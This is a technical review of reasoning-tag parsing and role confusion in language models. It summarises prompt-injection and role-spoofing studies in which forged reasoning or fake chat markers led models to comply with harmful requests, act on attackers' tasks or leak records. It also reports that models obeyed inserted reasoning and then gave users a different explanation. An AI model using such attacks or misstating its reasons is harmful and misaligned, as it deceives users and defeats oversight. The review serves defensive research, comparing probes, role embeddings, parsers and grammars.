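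The developers then added examples with shortened reasoning to the training data, and both problems disappeared. The change in answer length matters because a model can stop writing second tags and still reason in its answer.

Twist and colleagues found that overflows became much rarer as the Qwen3 models grew from 8 to 32 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen3-VL models with added penalties for the four faults they describe. With reasoning off, the share of faulty answers was 13 and 14 percentage points lower than after training on correctness alone, and accuracy differed by less than one point.

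Recent models mostly keep to a required format. *ArgGYM* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning with arguments that new information can defeat, requires a tagged answer region, and most of the configurations tested nearly always supplied one. The main exceptions were the two smallest Qwen3.5 models, which supplied one in only 32.4 and 28.7 per cent of responses because most of their outputs hit the length limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large commercial model, also left the region out sometimes. Counting only the responses that contained it raised the model's score by 3.2 to 3.9 points.

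How often a model gets the tags wrong also depends heavily on the task. Before fine-tuning their models, Twist and colleagues measured how often each failed to produce complete reasoning that a parser could separate from the answer. The table shows the percentage of failures on each task, based on 256 questions per task.

| Model | Chemistry | School maths (GSM8K) | Programming (EvalPlus) |
|---|---|---|---|
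| Qwen3-8B | 27.0 | 1.6 | 6.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 16.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Llama-R1-8B | 42.6 | 6.2 | 8.6 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | 27.0 | 0.0 | 10.2 |

The parser found no reasoning in Llama-R1-8B's failed outputs, while in the other models' failures the reasoning began but never finished. All four are small models from 2025, so larger and newer ones may do much better. But an operator who tested Nemotron on school maths would have seen no errors, even though they occurred in a quarter of chemistry questions.

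Later training can also make a model stop separating its reasoning from its answer. Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on 2,674 chemistry questions with explained answers but no separate reasoning. Its accuracy on chemistry rose from 28.9 per cent to more than 50, but the share of its outputs with valid reasoning fell from 73 per cent to zero. A company that checked only the model's answers would have seen the improvement and missed the loss of reasoning.

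Twist and colleagues prevented much of this by not training the model to imitate the empty reasoning block, which kept valid reasoning in 81.4 per cent of Qwen3-8B's chemistry outputs. Training on complete reasoning written by GPT-5-mini, with closing tags in place, worked even better for Qwen3-8B. But afterwards, for reasons they do not know, Olmo-3-7B left its reasoning unclosed in 78.1 per cent of GSM8K outputs, up from 0.4 per cent.

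Training a model not to quote tags is harder, because a quoted tag may be part of a correct answer. A model trained never to write the tag couldn't show a developer the format. It could learn to spell the tag differently when mentioning it, but it would have to do so every time, including in its private reasoning. A low average error rate on benchmarks would offer little reassurance, since benchmark questions rarely concern tags and a user can ask about them as often as they like.

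## Outside text that imitates the model's own reasoning

If a web page or a user's message contains text that imitates the model's hidden reasoning, the model may treat that text as its own. Even a perfect reasoning parser cannot catch this, because it reads only the model's output.

This error is a form of role confusion. Roles carry authority because developers train models to follow a user's instructions, treat tool results as information and act on the conclusions of their own reasoning. A model that mistakes text for the output of a more trusted role can give it that role's authority.

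### What a model does with inserted reasoning

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how far models follow reasoning that someone else has written. They prepared 50 requests for lists of five, such as the greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each had one item that the models almost always named, in this case Einstein. They then inserted a short passage into the model's real hidden region, instructing the model to omit that item, and let it continue. Some passages gave a plausible reason, such as that pseudo-scientific groups misuse Einstein's name. Others gave hatred of humans as the reason.

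Three models answered every request 100 times in each of three conditions, for a total of 45,000 answers. Of these, 30,000 had inserted reasoning. The researchers also asked the models why they had left the item out. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Named the item, nothing inserted | Named it, plausible reason inserted | Named it, hostile reason inserted | Admitted the plausible reason | Admitted the hostile reason |
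|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7 | 43.6 | 26.4 | 35.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8 | 7.1 | 8.1 | 70.9 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 13.9 | 7.8 | 14.2 | 1.0 |

The models usually obeyed the inserted passage, even when its reason was absurd, and then gave the user a different explanation. Chat templates often drop old reasoning before the next turn, which would make an honest explanation impossible. But some replies described the passage, so at least in those cases the model could still read it. The admission rates are on the low side because a reply counted only if it repeated the reason and presented it as the model's own.

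Hao and colleagues could write directly into the hidden region, which someone who controls only a web page cannot do. Their result therefore indicates how much an attacker could achieve with a successful forgery, but not how easy it is to make one.

In a small case study in the same paper, the researchers put one passage in three different places while asking DeepSeek-R1 for the most important American presidents. The model left Lincoln off the list each time. When the passage was in the user's message, the model attributed this decision to the user, although the passage described it as the model's own. The model adopted the decision as its own only when the passage was in the hidden region. Placement clearly mattered here, but the study used a single question, and the passage was an angry outburst that hardly resembled normal reasoning, so a better imitation might have produced a different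 result.

### Role probes and the case for style

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that when a text's style and its tags conflict, the model relies on the style. They added forged reasoning to 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. Six OpenAI models complied with at most 4 per cent of the plain requests, but with an average of 60 per cent when the user's message included forged reasoning, ranging from 17 per cent to more than 80.

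Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones (60 per cent against 63), so success apparently did not depend on the quality of the argument. Style mattered much more. When another model rewrote the forgeries in ordinary prose but kept their arguments, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent.

These figures do not show whether a model treated the forgery as its own reasoning or as persuasive text from the user. To distinguish these possibilities, Ye and colleagues built role probes. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally for each token.

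Ordinary conversations are poor training data for such a probe. Text in user tags nearly always sounds like a user, so the probe might learn to recognise the style and ignore the tags. Ye and colleagues therefore took 250 passages of web text and made five copies of each, tagged as system text, user text, reasoning, answer and tool result. The copies had the same words, so a probe could tell them apart only by the effect of the tags. Answers normally come after a reasoning block, so the researchers added random filler to keep a token's position from revealing its role.

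For a token *t* with activations *h*ₜ, the probe gives each role *r* a probability:

P(*r* | *h*ₜ) = exp(*w*ᵣ·*h*ₜ + *b*ᵣ) / Σₛ exp(*w*ₛ·*h*ₜ + *b*ₛ)

The sum runs over all the roles. The probe learns the weights *w* and *b* from the tagged copies. Ye and colleagues use "CoTness" for the probability that the probe assigns to the reasoning role for a given token. The name comes from "chain of thought", a common term for a model's written reasoning.

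Ye and colleagues tried the probe on a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b. With correct tags, the model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the user's messages and 5 per cent for the answers. Without any tags, the reasoning still scored 83 per cent. When the whole conversation was in user tags, the reasoning scored 85 per cent on CoTness and only 2 per cent on the user role. The probe had learned to detect tags, yet it still identified reasoning when the tags were missing or wrong. They conclude that the model represents "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" in the same way.

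The result held for other roles and models. Users' messages from 200 real conversations were tagged as tool results, roughly like a planted instruction that an agent reads in a tool result. On four open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, the probes assigned 76 to 88 per cent to the user role and less than 20 per cent to the tool role.

Probe scores also predicted which attacks would succeed against gpt-oss-20b. Among 626 attempts with original or rewritten forgeries, the success rate rose from 9 per cent in the group with the lowest CoTness to 90 per cent in the group with the highest. In another 1,000 attempts, a web page contained the same command with different introductions. The success rate rose from 2 per cent where the command scored lowest on the user role to 70 per cent where it scored highest. Introductions that stated a user was speaking were more effective, but the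 score still predicted success after the researchers accounted for that.

Style is therefore the strongest cue in this account, but a text's position and plain statements about its source can also shift the scores. Untagged text near the start of a prompt scored close to 100 per cent on the system role, while a correctly tagged system message placed 100 tokens in scored about 5 per cent.

Ye and colleagues found that several current models are bad at distinguishing their own privileged text from untrusted input, but they leave open whether different training could produce reliable boundaries. Willison (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, a blog post about the paper, overstates this result by taking it to confirm that models cannot make the distinction.

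### Models that rely on different cues

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that tracking roles should be easy. If the server encodes typed markers as ordinary tokens, reserved markers appear only at real boundaries, so a model just has to find the latest reserved marker that opens a message and read the role name that follows it.

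The researchers tested whether tool results could impersonate a user, which they call role spoofing. Their spoofs imitated both a user's writing style and the markers of a chat template. On AgentDojo, they added a control condition in which the real user asked for the attacker's task. This was needed because a model may refuse a harmful task whoever asks for it, so a refusal alone does not show that it noticed the impostor. The table gives the percentage of the attacker's tasks that each model carried out, starting with the highest ratio.

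| Model | Real user asks (control) | Tool result asks | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6 | 29.7 | 103.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9 | 45.2 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8 | 47.8 | 96.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6 | 61.7 | 92.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5 | 43.2 | 65.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8 | 22.0 | 63.1 |

GPT-5.4 did almost as much for the impostor as for the real user, though without the control it would seem to have resisted about half the attacks. Claude Opus 5's ratio is above 100, but by less than the margin of error.

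Edelman and colleagues also built a simpler test in which the user's and attacker's tasks came from the same pool, so that a task's type would not reveal who had set it. The attack succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it succeeded 72.5 per cent of the time. That model had a ratio of 96.3 per cent on AgentDojo, so its lower figure here does not indicate general resistance.

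The permissive threat model let the attacker put any characters into a tool result without escaping. Many tools escape their results, rewriting characters such as quotation marks and line breaks so that software reads them as data. AgentDojo normally does this with a format called YAML, so the main results are not comparable with ordinary AgentDojo scores. Stricter formatting did not reliably stop the attack, however. With YAML, the attack did not work on Claude Opus 5, but the ratio for GPT-5.4 was still 86.6 per cent. With JSON, it worked on both models, with ratios of 82.6 and 83.6 per cent.

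The attacker had no reserved tokens in these tests. Zhan and colleagues found that, on most models, forged markers lost much of their effect when they did not use reserved token IDs, but a spoof that also sounds like a user can evidently work without those IDs.

Edelman and colleagues tested which cue misled each model by asking it whether a particular message was a tool result. In one version, they pasted several real messages into a single message, so a user's words might appear inside a tool result with no fake markers around them. In the other, they added fake markers to messages filled with random web text, which gives no clue about who is speaking.

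Gemini 3.6 Flash rarely made errors on misleading content but failed on fake markers. GPT-5.4 made errors more often on misleading content than on fake markers. The results changed with the wording of the question, so they do not establish that each model relies on a fixed mix of cues.

### Training against one cue

Edelman and colleagues then trained a tiny transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to see how such habits might arise. The messages in its training data were strings of meaningless tokens, but users and tools differed in how often they used each token, so a message's content hinted at who had sent it. The right reply depended on who had spoken last.

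Training had three stages, modelled on those of a real system. In the first stage, 90 per cent of conversations had no markers and the rest had markers made of ordinary tokens. The second stage used reserved markers, as in normal chat training. In the third stage, half the conversations contained a message that sounded like it came from the wrong speaker, and the model learned to reply according to the actual speaker.

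After the second stage, the model ignored fake markers but was fooled by misleading content. After the third, the reverse was true, and an attack that used both worked after either stage. The model had learned to rely on structure without learning to tell real structure from fake.

A mathematical construction in the same paper helps explain this. Edelman and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can track roles correctly. In a simplified form, the network gives each earlier position *j* a score and reads the speaker's role from the position with the highest one:

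score(*j*) = κ*j* + β(roleⱼ + realⱼ + η·fakeⱼ)

The term roleⱼ is 1 if the token is the word "user" or "tool", realⱼ is 1 if it follows a real start marker, and fakeⱼ is 1 if it follows an imitation. κ slightly favors recent tokens, and β is so large that recency only breaks ties. η, between 0 and 1, sets how much an imitation counts.

Suppose a tool result contains a forged user header. Leaving recency aside, the real tool header scores 2β and the forged one scores β + ηβ. If η is 0, the real header scores higher. If η is 1, the two tie, and recency gives the forged header the higher score because it comes later.

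When the training data contain no fake markers, fakeⱼ is always 0 and every value of η gives the same replies, so training does not favor the safe rule. In the toy model, there was also some reason to expect the unsafe rule, because ordinary-token markers had marked real boundaries in the first stage. The proof does not show that training selects either rule.

The researchers tested part of this on Qwen3.5-27B by training one copy against misleading content and another against fake markers. The table shows the percentage of speakers each copy identified correctly when tested on attacks that were not in the training data.

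| Test | Original model | Trained against misleading content | Trained against fake markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Misleading content | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Fake markers in Qwen's own format | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Fake markers in other formats | 0 | 36.2 | 100 |

Protection against one cue barely carried over to the other. But the original model already failed completely against both kinds of attack, so this experiment could not show that training makes a real model more dependent on markers, as it did with the toy model.

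### What the two accounts disagree about

Edelman and colleagues say that Ye and colleagues hypothesize that models determine roles from style alone, which overstates the difference between the two groups' views. Ye and colleagues describe style as dominant, and one of their main experiments varied stated sources and imitation chat headers, which Edelman and colleagues would class as structure.

The teams also measured different things. Ye and colleagues read activations in open-weight models, while the attribution test recorded models' answers. In the probe experiments, style outweighed real tags, whereas the structure that misled Gemini 3.6 Flash was fake. The same model could easily ignore a real tag when the style contradicts it and follow a fake one when the style gives no clue.

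They do disagree about how generally style dominates. Ye and colleagues present its dominance as a property of models across families. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely misled by content in the wrong role, so it is a counterexample if its answers reflect how it tracks roles in practice. Ye and colleagues did not probe that model, so they may have measured their four models correctly but generalised too broadly.

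Their statement that the boundary "does not exist in latent space" (in the model's activations) is also too strong. In their own data, moving users' messages into tool tags raised the tool score from 0–5 per cent to 9–20 per cent, so the tags had a weak effect. A mixture of cues that varies by model fits the evidence better, including Hao and colleagues' case study, in which DeepSeek-R1 attributed the same words to different sources depending on where they were placed.

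### Attacks in the model's own style

Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (*I Think, Therefore I Attack*, 2026) tested forged reasoning on agents in November 2026. They asked two large open-weight models to summarise a business document containing planted text meant to trigger unauthorised actions on an isolated test network. Text written in the target model's own reasoning style succeeded in up to 50 per cent of runs, though the success rate differed greatly between the two models. Text that expressed the same goals in a user's voice never succeeded.

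This contrast probably exaggerates the effect of style. The researchers got the planted reasoning by asking the target model to carry out the same tasks, so the text also contained the model's plan for doing them. They acknowledge this problem and suggest testing style and plan separately.

Removing the think tags from the planted text usually lowered the success rate but did not reduce it to zero. In a separate set of 6,000 single-message tests on three models, removing the tags made no clear difference on one model. Illendula and colleagues therefore call tag stripping an unreliable defence. It still helps somewhat on models that respond strongly to tags, but an operator would have to test each model to know whether it is one of them.

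The planted text in the single-message tests was meant to make models reveal customer records, and they did so in 629 runs. In about a fifth of these, the data appeared only in the hidden region, where a filter that checks only the visible answer would miss it. Illendula and colleagues recommend scanning both regions.

They also suggest a classifier that flags reasoning-like text in untrusted documents, but they did not build one. The classifier would have to let through harmless documents that quote a model's reasoning and still catch text from attackers who adjust their style to avoid it.

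### Marking the source of every token

A tag marks only the edge of a message, so a token in the middle of a long document carries no direct sign of its source. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, proposed adding such a sign to every token. To the usual vector for token *x*, *E*ₜₒₖₑₙ[*x*], their version adds a second learned vector for the token's role *h*:

*e* = *E*ₜₒₖₑₙ[*x*] + *E*ᵣₒₗₑ[*h*]

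The default roles are system, user, data and output. The application sets *h* according to where each piece of text came from, so the author of a web page cannot change it by rewording the page. The method needs only one extra vector per role.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B with and without these role embeddings and measured how often it resisted instructions planted in data. When the training data contained no attacks, adding role embeddings to special delimiters raised average resistance from 50.6 to 66.4 per cent. The largest gain, from 7.2 to 40.4 per cent, came against an attack that planted a fake earlier response followed by a new instruction.

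Even without role embeddings, models that had also trained on attacks resisted nearly all familiar attacks. For attacks placed differently, role embeddings raised average resistance from 82.9 to 90.3 per cent, but the most effective attack still succeeded in nearly a quarter of cases. Scores on a general test of instruction following changed by less than two points.

Wu and colleagues tested the defence in single-turn conversations on models of at most 13 billion parameters, and they report that it gives limited protection against attackers who adapt to it. Its default roles also class both reasoning and answers as output. An operator could add a separate role for reasoning, but these experiments do not show whether that would stop forged reasoning.

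*Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) extends the idea by adding a second learned vector for each role, which lets the adjustment vary from token to token. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) combines role embeddings with 12 new delimiter tokens, and a program determines each token's role by parsing those delimiters. If an outsider could get a real delimiter token into the prompt, the program would give the text after it the wrong embedding. Role embeddings therefore add protection independent of the delimiters only if the server takes each role from its own records of where the text came from.

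Another proposal changes the position numbers that mark the order of a model's tokens. Edelman and colleagues describe a method by Zihao Wang and colleagues (2025) that leaves gaps in the numbering between messages to help the model recognise where each begins and ends. The server assigns these numbers, so text inside a message should not be able to create a gap. Edelman and colleagues report that the method increased resistance to prompt injection.

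They also point out that none of these architectural proposals, including separate streams, was tested on forged special tokens. Wu and colleagues did test a fake response, which is a related kind of forgery, so their evidence is somewhat better than this remark suggests. But nobody has shown that these methods withstand spoofs as strong as the ones that fooled GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5.

### A separate stream for each role

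Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream LLMs*, abandon the single sequence. Their model processes several streams in parallel, like the columns of a table, with one column per role. At each step it reads a token from every input stream and writes a token, or a blank, in every output stream. If *y*ₜ⁽ʰ⁾ is the token in stream *h* at step *t*, the model computes

P(*y*ₜ⁽ʰ⁾ | all tokens before step *t*, in every stream)

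Each stream has its own position numbers and its own learned vector, a form of role embedding that the model adds to every token in that stream. A user who types a marker for another role only adds text to the user's stream.

Putting reasoning and answers in different columns would also let a server hide the reasoning by discarding its column, without looking for a closing tag. The model could still write reasoning in the answer column, as models now sometimes keep reasoning after a closing tag.

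Su and colleagues trained two small base models on the same data in single-stream and multi-stream form, without examples of attacks. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on three tests. The attacker plants instructions in data in StruQ and addresses the model directly in TensorTrust and Gandalf.

| Model | Format | StruQ | TensorTrust | Gandalf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Single stream | 76.0 | 75.6 | 97.6 |
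| Qwen2.5-7B | Separate streams | 42.2 | 54.8 | 96.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Single stream | 80.7 | 74.6 | 98.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Separate streams | 41.9 | 47.1 | 95.7 |

Separate streams helped considerably on two tests but barely on Gandalf, where the attacker can keep trying to extract a single secret. It is unsurprising that some attacks still succeed, since every stream can influence every other. The design marks where text came from but does not stop the model from obeying it.

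These tests used only system, user and assistant streams, with the attack in the user stream. Su and colleagues did build models with separate reasoning streams for other experiments, but did not test them against forged reasoning. The single-stream models in the comparison also had little training, so the gains over a heavily trained commercial model could be smaller.

### Probes that flag a misattributed source

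Edelman and colleagues propose detecting the model's mistakes without changing the model. The server knows the true source of every message, so it can compare that source with the one the model attributes to the message.

Asking the model where a passage came from was an unreliable way to detect spoofs. Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B misattributed every ordinary spoof when asked, which revealed the attack. But when the planted text also told the model how to answer such questions, this check caught only 25 per cent of spoofs on Qwen and none on Gemma. It also requires an extra question for each passage.

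A probe avoids both problems because it reads activations the model has already computed. Edelman and colleagues trained theirs to distinguish tool results from user and assistant messages. The training data were fake conversations with real role markers around random tokens, so the probe could not rely on style. If any token in a tool result scores as though it came from the user or the assistant, the server flags the whole result. The server uses the highest score because an attacker could lower the average by hiding a spoof in a long harmless document.

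The probes caught more than 99 per cent of successful spoofs and flagged no clean conversations. They also caught every spoof designed to defeat the direct question. Probes based on Ye and colleagues' method did worse, even though Edelman and colleagues picked the best of more than 100 versions for each model. Edelman and colleagues credit their own results to training on whole conversations, whereas Ye and colleagues had trained on single messages.

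The probes raised no false alarms on the 2,156 conversations in the clean test set, but the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as one in 700. That would matter for an agent that reads thousands of tool results a day. The figures also count only spoofs that had fooled the model at least once in eight runs. This is reasonable because the others did no harm, but it means that the probes were not tested as a filter for every attempted attack.

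Edelman and colleagues did not test the probe against text optimised to evade it. A probe also needs access to a model's activations, so a company that uses someone else's hosted model cannot add one. Finally, the probe detects only impersonation, so it would not flag a planted instruction that the model follows while correctly recognising it as part of a tool result.

Neither Edelman and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues tested their probes as detectors of forged reasoning. Edelman and colleagues' probes have no separate category for reasoning, and their tests used text that impersonated users or whole conversations. Ye and colleagues included a reasoning category but used it to study attacks, leaving its value as a detector to later work.

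## Stricter parsing and constrained output

A server can keep its tags in the text stream and still make them much harder to misread by applying the same parsing rules everywhere and by stopping the model from writing output that breaks the format.

vLLM's 2025 parsers followed different rules for different models, and sometimes for the same model in different delivery modes. Around the middle of 2026 its developers introduced a parser engine, a single program that reads many formats from a short description of each. Version 0.22.1 of vLLM did not yet have it.

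### How vLLM's parser engine works

vLLM passes each new piece of output through a scanner, a lexer and a state machine. The scanner compares each new token's ID with a list of the format's reserved tokens. It labels each match as a tag and groups the rest as text, so it finds reserved tags before any text matching begins.

The scanner receives both token IDs and characters, but the characters can arrive late because the detokenizer, which turns IDs into text, sometimes holds them back until more tokens have arrived. The ID of CLOSE, the closing think tag, can therefore arrive before the last words of the reasoning. If the engine switched to the answer at once, those words would appear in the visible answer. To prevent this, the scanner waits for the tag's characters to arrive and splits the text at the tag.

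A tag's text may also appear twice, for instance when the model mentions a tool-call tag in a sentence and then writes a real one. If the scanner has to find the real tag's position from the text, it searches from the right so that it finds the real tag rather than the earlier mention. For tags it has set aside, it searches from the left. A comment in the code calls this correct when each tag's text appears once in sequence, so a mention in the wrong place could still cause an error, though only rarely.

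The lexer looks for tags in the remaining text. A tag may be split across pieces of output, so vLLM's lexer uses prefix buffering. It holds back any text that might be the start of a tag until more arrives, then either completes the tag or releases the text. If the held text is already a complete tag but could also be the start of a longer one, the lexer waits for the next piece.

The state machine tracks which part of the output the engine is in, such as the reasoning, the answer, or a tool call's name or arguments. A table gives the next state for each state and tag. For example, CLOSE moves the engine from reasoning to answer. According to vLLM's documentation, the current state alone determines how the engine classifies text between tags.

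### An output split in the middle of a tag

Suppose a format marks the end of the reasoning with the invented tag {END}, written in ordinary tokens. The model is calculating 17 times 6, and its output reaches the lexer in four pieces. The engine starts in the reasoning state.

| New piece | Sent as reasoning | Sent as answer | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add { | Add | | { |
| 60, 42} to get 102. {E | {60, 42} to get 102. | | {E |
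| ND}It is | | It is | |
| 102. | | 102. | |

The lexer holds the first brace because it could begin the tag, then releases it when the next piece shows that the brace belonged to a pair of numbers. That piece ends with two characters that could also begin the tag. The third piece completes the tag, and the engine removes it before moving to the answer state.

A parser without the buffer would have sent "{E" as reasoning and then failed to recognise "ND}" as the rest of a tag, so it would have treated the whole answer as reasoning. The buffer delays output by a few characters. If the model had stopped after the second piece, the lexer would have released "{E" as ordinary text, and the engine would have classed it as reasoning.

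### What the engine shares, and what it still hands over

vLLM's Qwen3 parser uses one table for both reasoning and tool calls, and the marker that opens a tool call also ends the reasoning. The component that enforces JSON now uses this rule, rather than its own, to determine where the reasoning ends. The parser also reads the request's reasoning setting and treats the whole output as an answer if reasoning is off.

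Treating a tool call as the end of the reasoning recovers calls from models that omit the closing tag, but it may also run a call that the model wrote only as a possibility. vLLM's developers declined a proposal with the same risk for GLM-5.1, so their choices differ between models.

The engine also fixes a bug in which the older code acted on a CLOSE from an earlier turn. When a format description lists the tokens that separate turns, the engine ignores any reasoning tags before the last of those tokens.

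In practice, however, the engine often runs as two copies. vLLM's server was built for separate reasoning and tool parsers, so it uses an adapter for each, and each adapter creates its own copy of the engine. The first copy separates out the reasoning with tool parsing switched off. The second starts in the answer state and looks for tool calls in the remaining text. Because both copies follow the same rules, they are less likely to parse the text inconsistently, but text still has to pass from one to the other.

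vLLM's source code contains several precautions for this handover. The server saves any reasoning from the current piece before it runs the tool parser, which prevents the loss of words that several developers traced in May 2026. It also passes on characters that the reasoning copy had held back, such as the first character of a tool-call tag. A further rule discards leftovers that would otherwise appear as a stray quotation mark in the answer.

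Recognizing tags by ID is not a complete solution either. A format description can tell the engine to match a tag by ID "rather than (or in addition to) text". If the engine uses both, it still treats a tag spelled out in ordinary tokens as real. When output goes through the adapters, the method for complete outputs passes on only the characters, so the engine has no token IDs to match. A model can also quote a tag by writing the reserved token itself, as a DeepSeek model did while reasoning about its own control tokens, and that token has the same ID as a real boundary.

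### Which formats use it

Qwen3's parser uses the engine, and one of the engine's settings is for IBM's Granite format. vLLM's documentation from November 2026 describes the parsers for Inkling and Muse Spark as single state machines, which suggests that they use the engine too. It also lists combined parsers for GLM-4.7, Kimi K2, Gemma 4, Nemotron V3 and many others, but doesn't state which of them use the engine.

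vLLM's documentation from September 2026 still listed a separate reasoning parser of the older type for DeepSeek-R1. In June, vLLM's parser for DeepSeek-V3 was also of that type. It used the R1 parser when a request turned reasoning on, and otherwise used a parser that separates nothing. The gpt-oss models have their own parser, which uses OpenAI's harmony format and works from token IDs in both delivery modes.

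Another parser on the November list takes its rules from a response template, a description of the output format that comes with the model's files. vLLM can derive a grammar for tool calls and answers from the same template, so a change to the format needs only one edit. This approach resembles the advice from language-theoretic security to generate parsers from a specification. The server also checks at startup that the tokenizer has everything the chosen parsers need. An operator who pairs a model with the wrong parser may therefore get an error before any user sends a message, but the check cannot detect a parser that finds all its tokens and misreads their order.

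### Forbidding tokens that would break the format

A parser reads what the model has already written, while constrained decoding prevents the model from choosing any token that the format does not allow at that point.

Before each token, the model assigns a probability P(*x*) to every token *x* in its vocabulary. A grammar determines the set *A* of tokens that may come next. The server sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest:

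P′(*x*) = P(*x*) / Σ P(*y*), for *x* in *A*, where the sum runs over every *y* in *A*

Suppose the model is still inside its reasoning and gives a probability of 0.5 to the token that ends the output, 0.3 to CLOSE and 0.2 to the word "so". The grammar forbids the end token here because the output would have no closing tag. Dividing the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.5, gives CLOSE a probability of 0.6 and "so" a probability of 0.4.

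A grammar for tagged reasoning can be very simple:

output = OPEN, text, CLOSE, text, end token

Here "text" means any number of ordinary tokens. Under this grammar, every output that reaches the end token has exactly one opening tag and one closing tag, in the right order. This would have prevented the fine-tuned Olmo model from stopping in the middle of its reasoning, which it often did.

The guarantee does not cover outputs that hit the length limit. A loop consists of ordinary tokens, so the grammar allows it to continue until the tokens run out. To ensure the reasoning closes in time, the server has to write the closing tag itself. The server described in vllm-mlx's *parsing and structured output* does this when the model uses up its reasoning budget, then blocks reasoning tags from reappearing in the answer.

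Stricter parsing and constrained output act only on the tags, so the model may keep reasoning in the answer, as Koh and colleagues found. Blocking a second tag also removes the sign that would alert the operator to this.

A grammar of this kind cannot guarantee that each region contains the right sort of text. "Seven sixes are 42" could be a step in the reasoning or the answer to a child's question, and the tokens are the same either way. A narrower grammar can help if the application needs only a narrow answer. For example, the model cannot write its reasoning in an answer that must be a whole number, but it can in a JSON format with a free-text field for an explanation.

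Servers also tend to apply the grammar only after the reasoning has ended. vLLM builds its grammar for tool calls without a reasoning part. Modular's server, as documented in *ReasoningParser*, checks the prompt to predict whether the model will start by reasoning, so that it can suspend the grammar during that reasoning. Constrained decoding in these systems therefore depends on the boundary between reasoning and answer and does little to protect it.

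For some structured requests, NVIDIA tells Dynamo operators to configure two reasoning parsers. The model server's parser determines when the grammar starts, and Dynamo's parser fills the reasoning field. If the two parsers separate the reasoning from the answer differently, the server may enforce JSON on text that Dynamo returns as reasoning, or leave the answer unrestricted.

The grammar can also be too permissive. When a request allows either a tool call or an answer in a fixed format, vLLM combines a grammar for each. Its usual grammar for optional tool calls also accepts plain text, which would make the fixed format meaningless, according to a comment in the code, because the model could always produce plain text instead. vLLM therefore uses the stricter version of the tool-call grammar, which requires a call. If its grammar software does not support the requested format, vLLM logs a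 warning and leaves the tool calls unconstrained, so an operator who never reads the log could believe that the guarantee still applies.

### Escaped and random delimiters

The engine and the grammar deal with the model's output. To stop outsiders from putting tags into the prompt, an operator can escape them by changing their characters so that the tokenizer no longer recognises them. This needs no access to the tokenizer, but like PHP's old magic_quotes setting, it alters text regardless of what the text is for. A programmer who asks why a chat template fails would get an answer about an altered template. Escaping also requires a complete list of tags, which many tokenizer configurations lack. Zhan and colleagues' separate encoding of untrusted text avoids both problems.

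Escaping does not stop a model from misjudging who is speaking. Edelman and colleagues' attacks worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 even when JSON formatting escaped the tool results.

Another option is to choose a delimiter that people are unlikely to type. Some Kimi models use unusual Unicode characters, which make accidental matches rare, but anyone can look them up. A random delimiter generated for each request is much harder to forge. With 128 random bits, a single guess has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of succeeding. The model may still repeat the delimiter where an outsider can read it, so the server should not use it twice.

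Random delimiters work better in the prompt than in the output. A model learns in training to write one particular closing tag. To use a new tag each time, the model would have to copy it from its instructions. The separation would then depend on the model following the prompt, as was apparently the case with Claude's antThinking tag. The server would also lose the benefit of a reserved ID, since the delimiter would consist of ordinary tokens.

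Willison raised a more basic objection in a May 2023 post, *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection*. A course for developers had recommended putting delimiters around a user's text so that the model would not mistake it for instructions. Willison pointed out that an attacker does not need to use the delimiters. In his demonstration, the text inside them made the original task look finished and then gave a new instruction, which the model followed.

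This objection applies to escaping, random delimiters and separate encoding, because all three assume that the model will follow a boundary that nobody can forge. Zhan and colleagues found that planted instructions in plain words often succeeded against most of the models they tested, which supports Willison's view. Protecting the markers can still be worthwhile, because forged markers with reserved IDs succeeded more often than plain words did.

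The objection does not apply to the parser engine, since planted text cannot change its fixed rules. It partly applies to constrained decoding. A model that follows a planted instruction still has to write valid JSON, but the JSON may contain what the attacker wanted.

### Withholding malformed output

A principle of language-theoretic security is to check a whole message before acting on any of it. A server that sends complete replies can do this with a model's output, and withhold or retry any reply with a missing or repeated tag. A server that streams replies can check only the text generated so far, so the user will already have read the supposed answer by the time a second closing tag shows that it was still reasoning.

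Strict checking would also block many replies from some models. It would have withheld about a third of QwQ-32B's replies in Koh and colleagues' tests after DEER cut the reasoning short.

Developers handle incomplete output differently. NVIDIA's *core.tokenizers.text.parsers.deepseek_r1_reasoning_parser* fails closed, treating all the text as reasoning if no closing tag follows. vLLM's gpt-oss parser fails open. If an output ends where the harmony format does not allow it to, the parser places the raw text of the unfinished message in the final channel, where the user can read it. This avoids a blank reply but might expose reasoning that had a damaged header.

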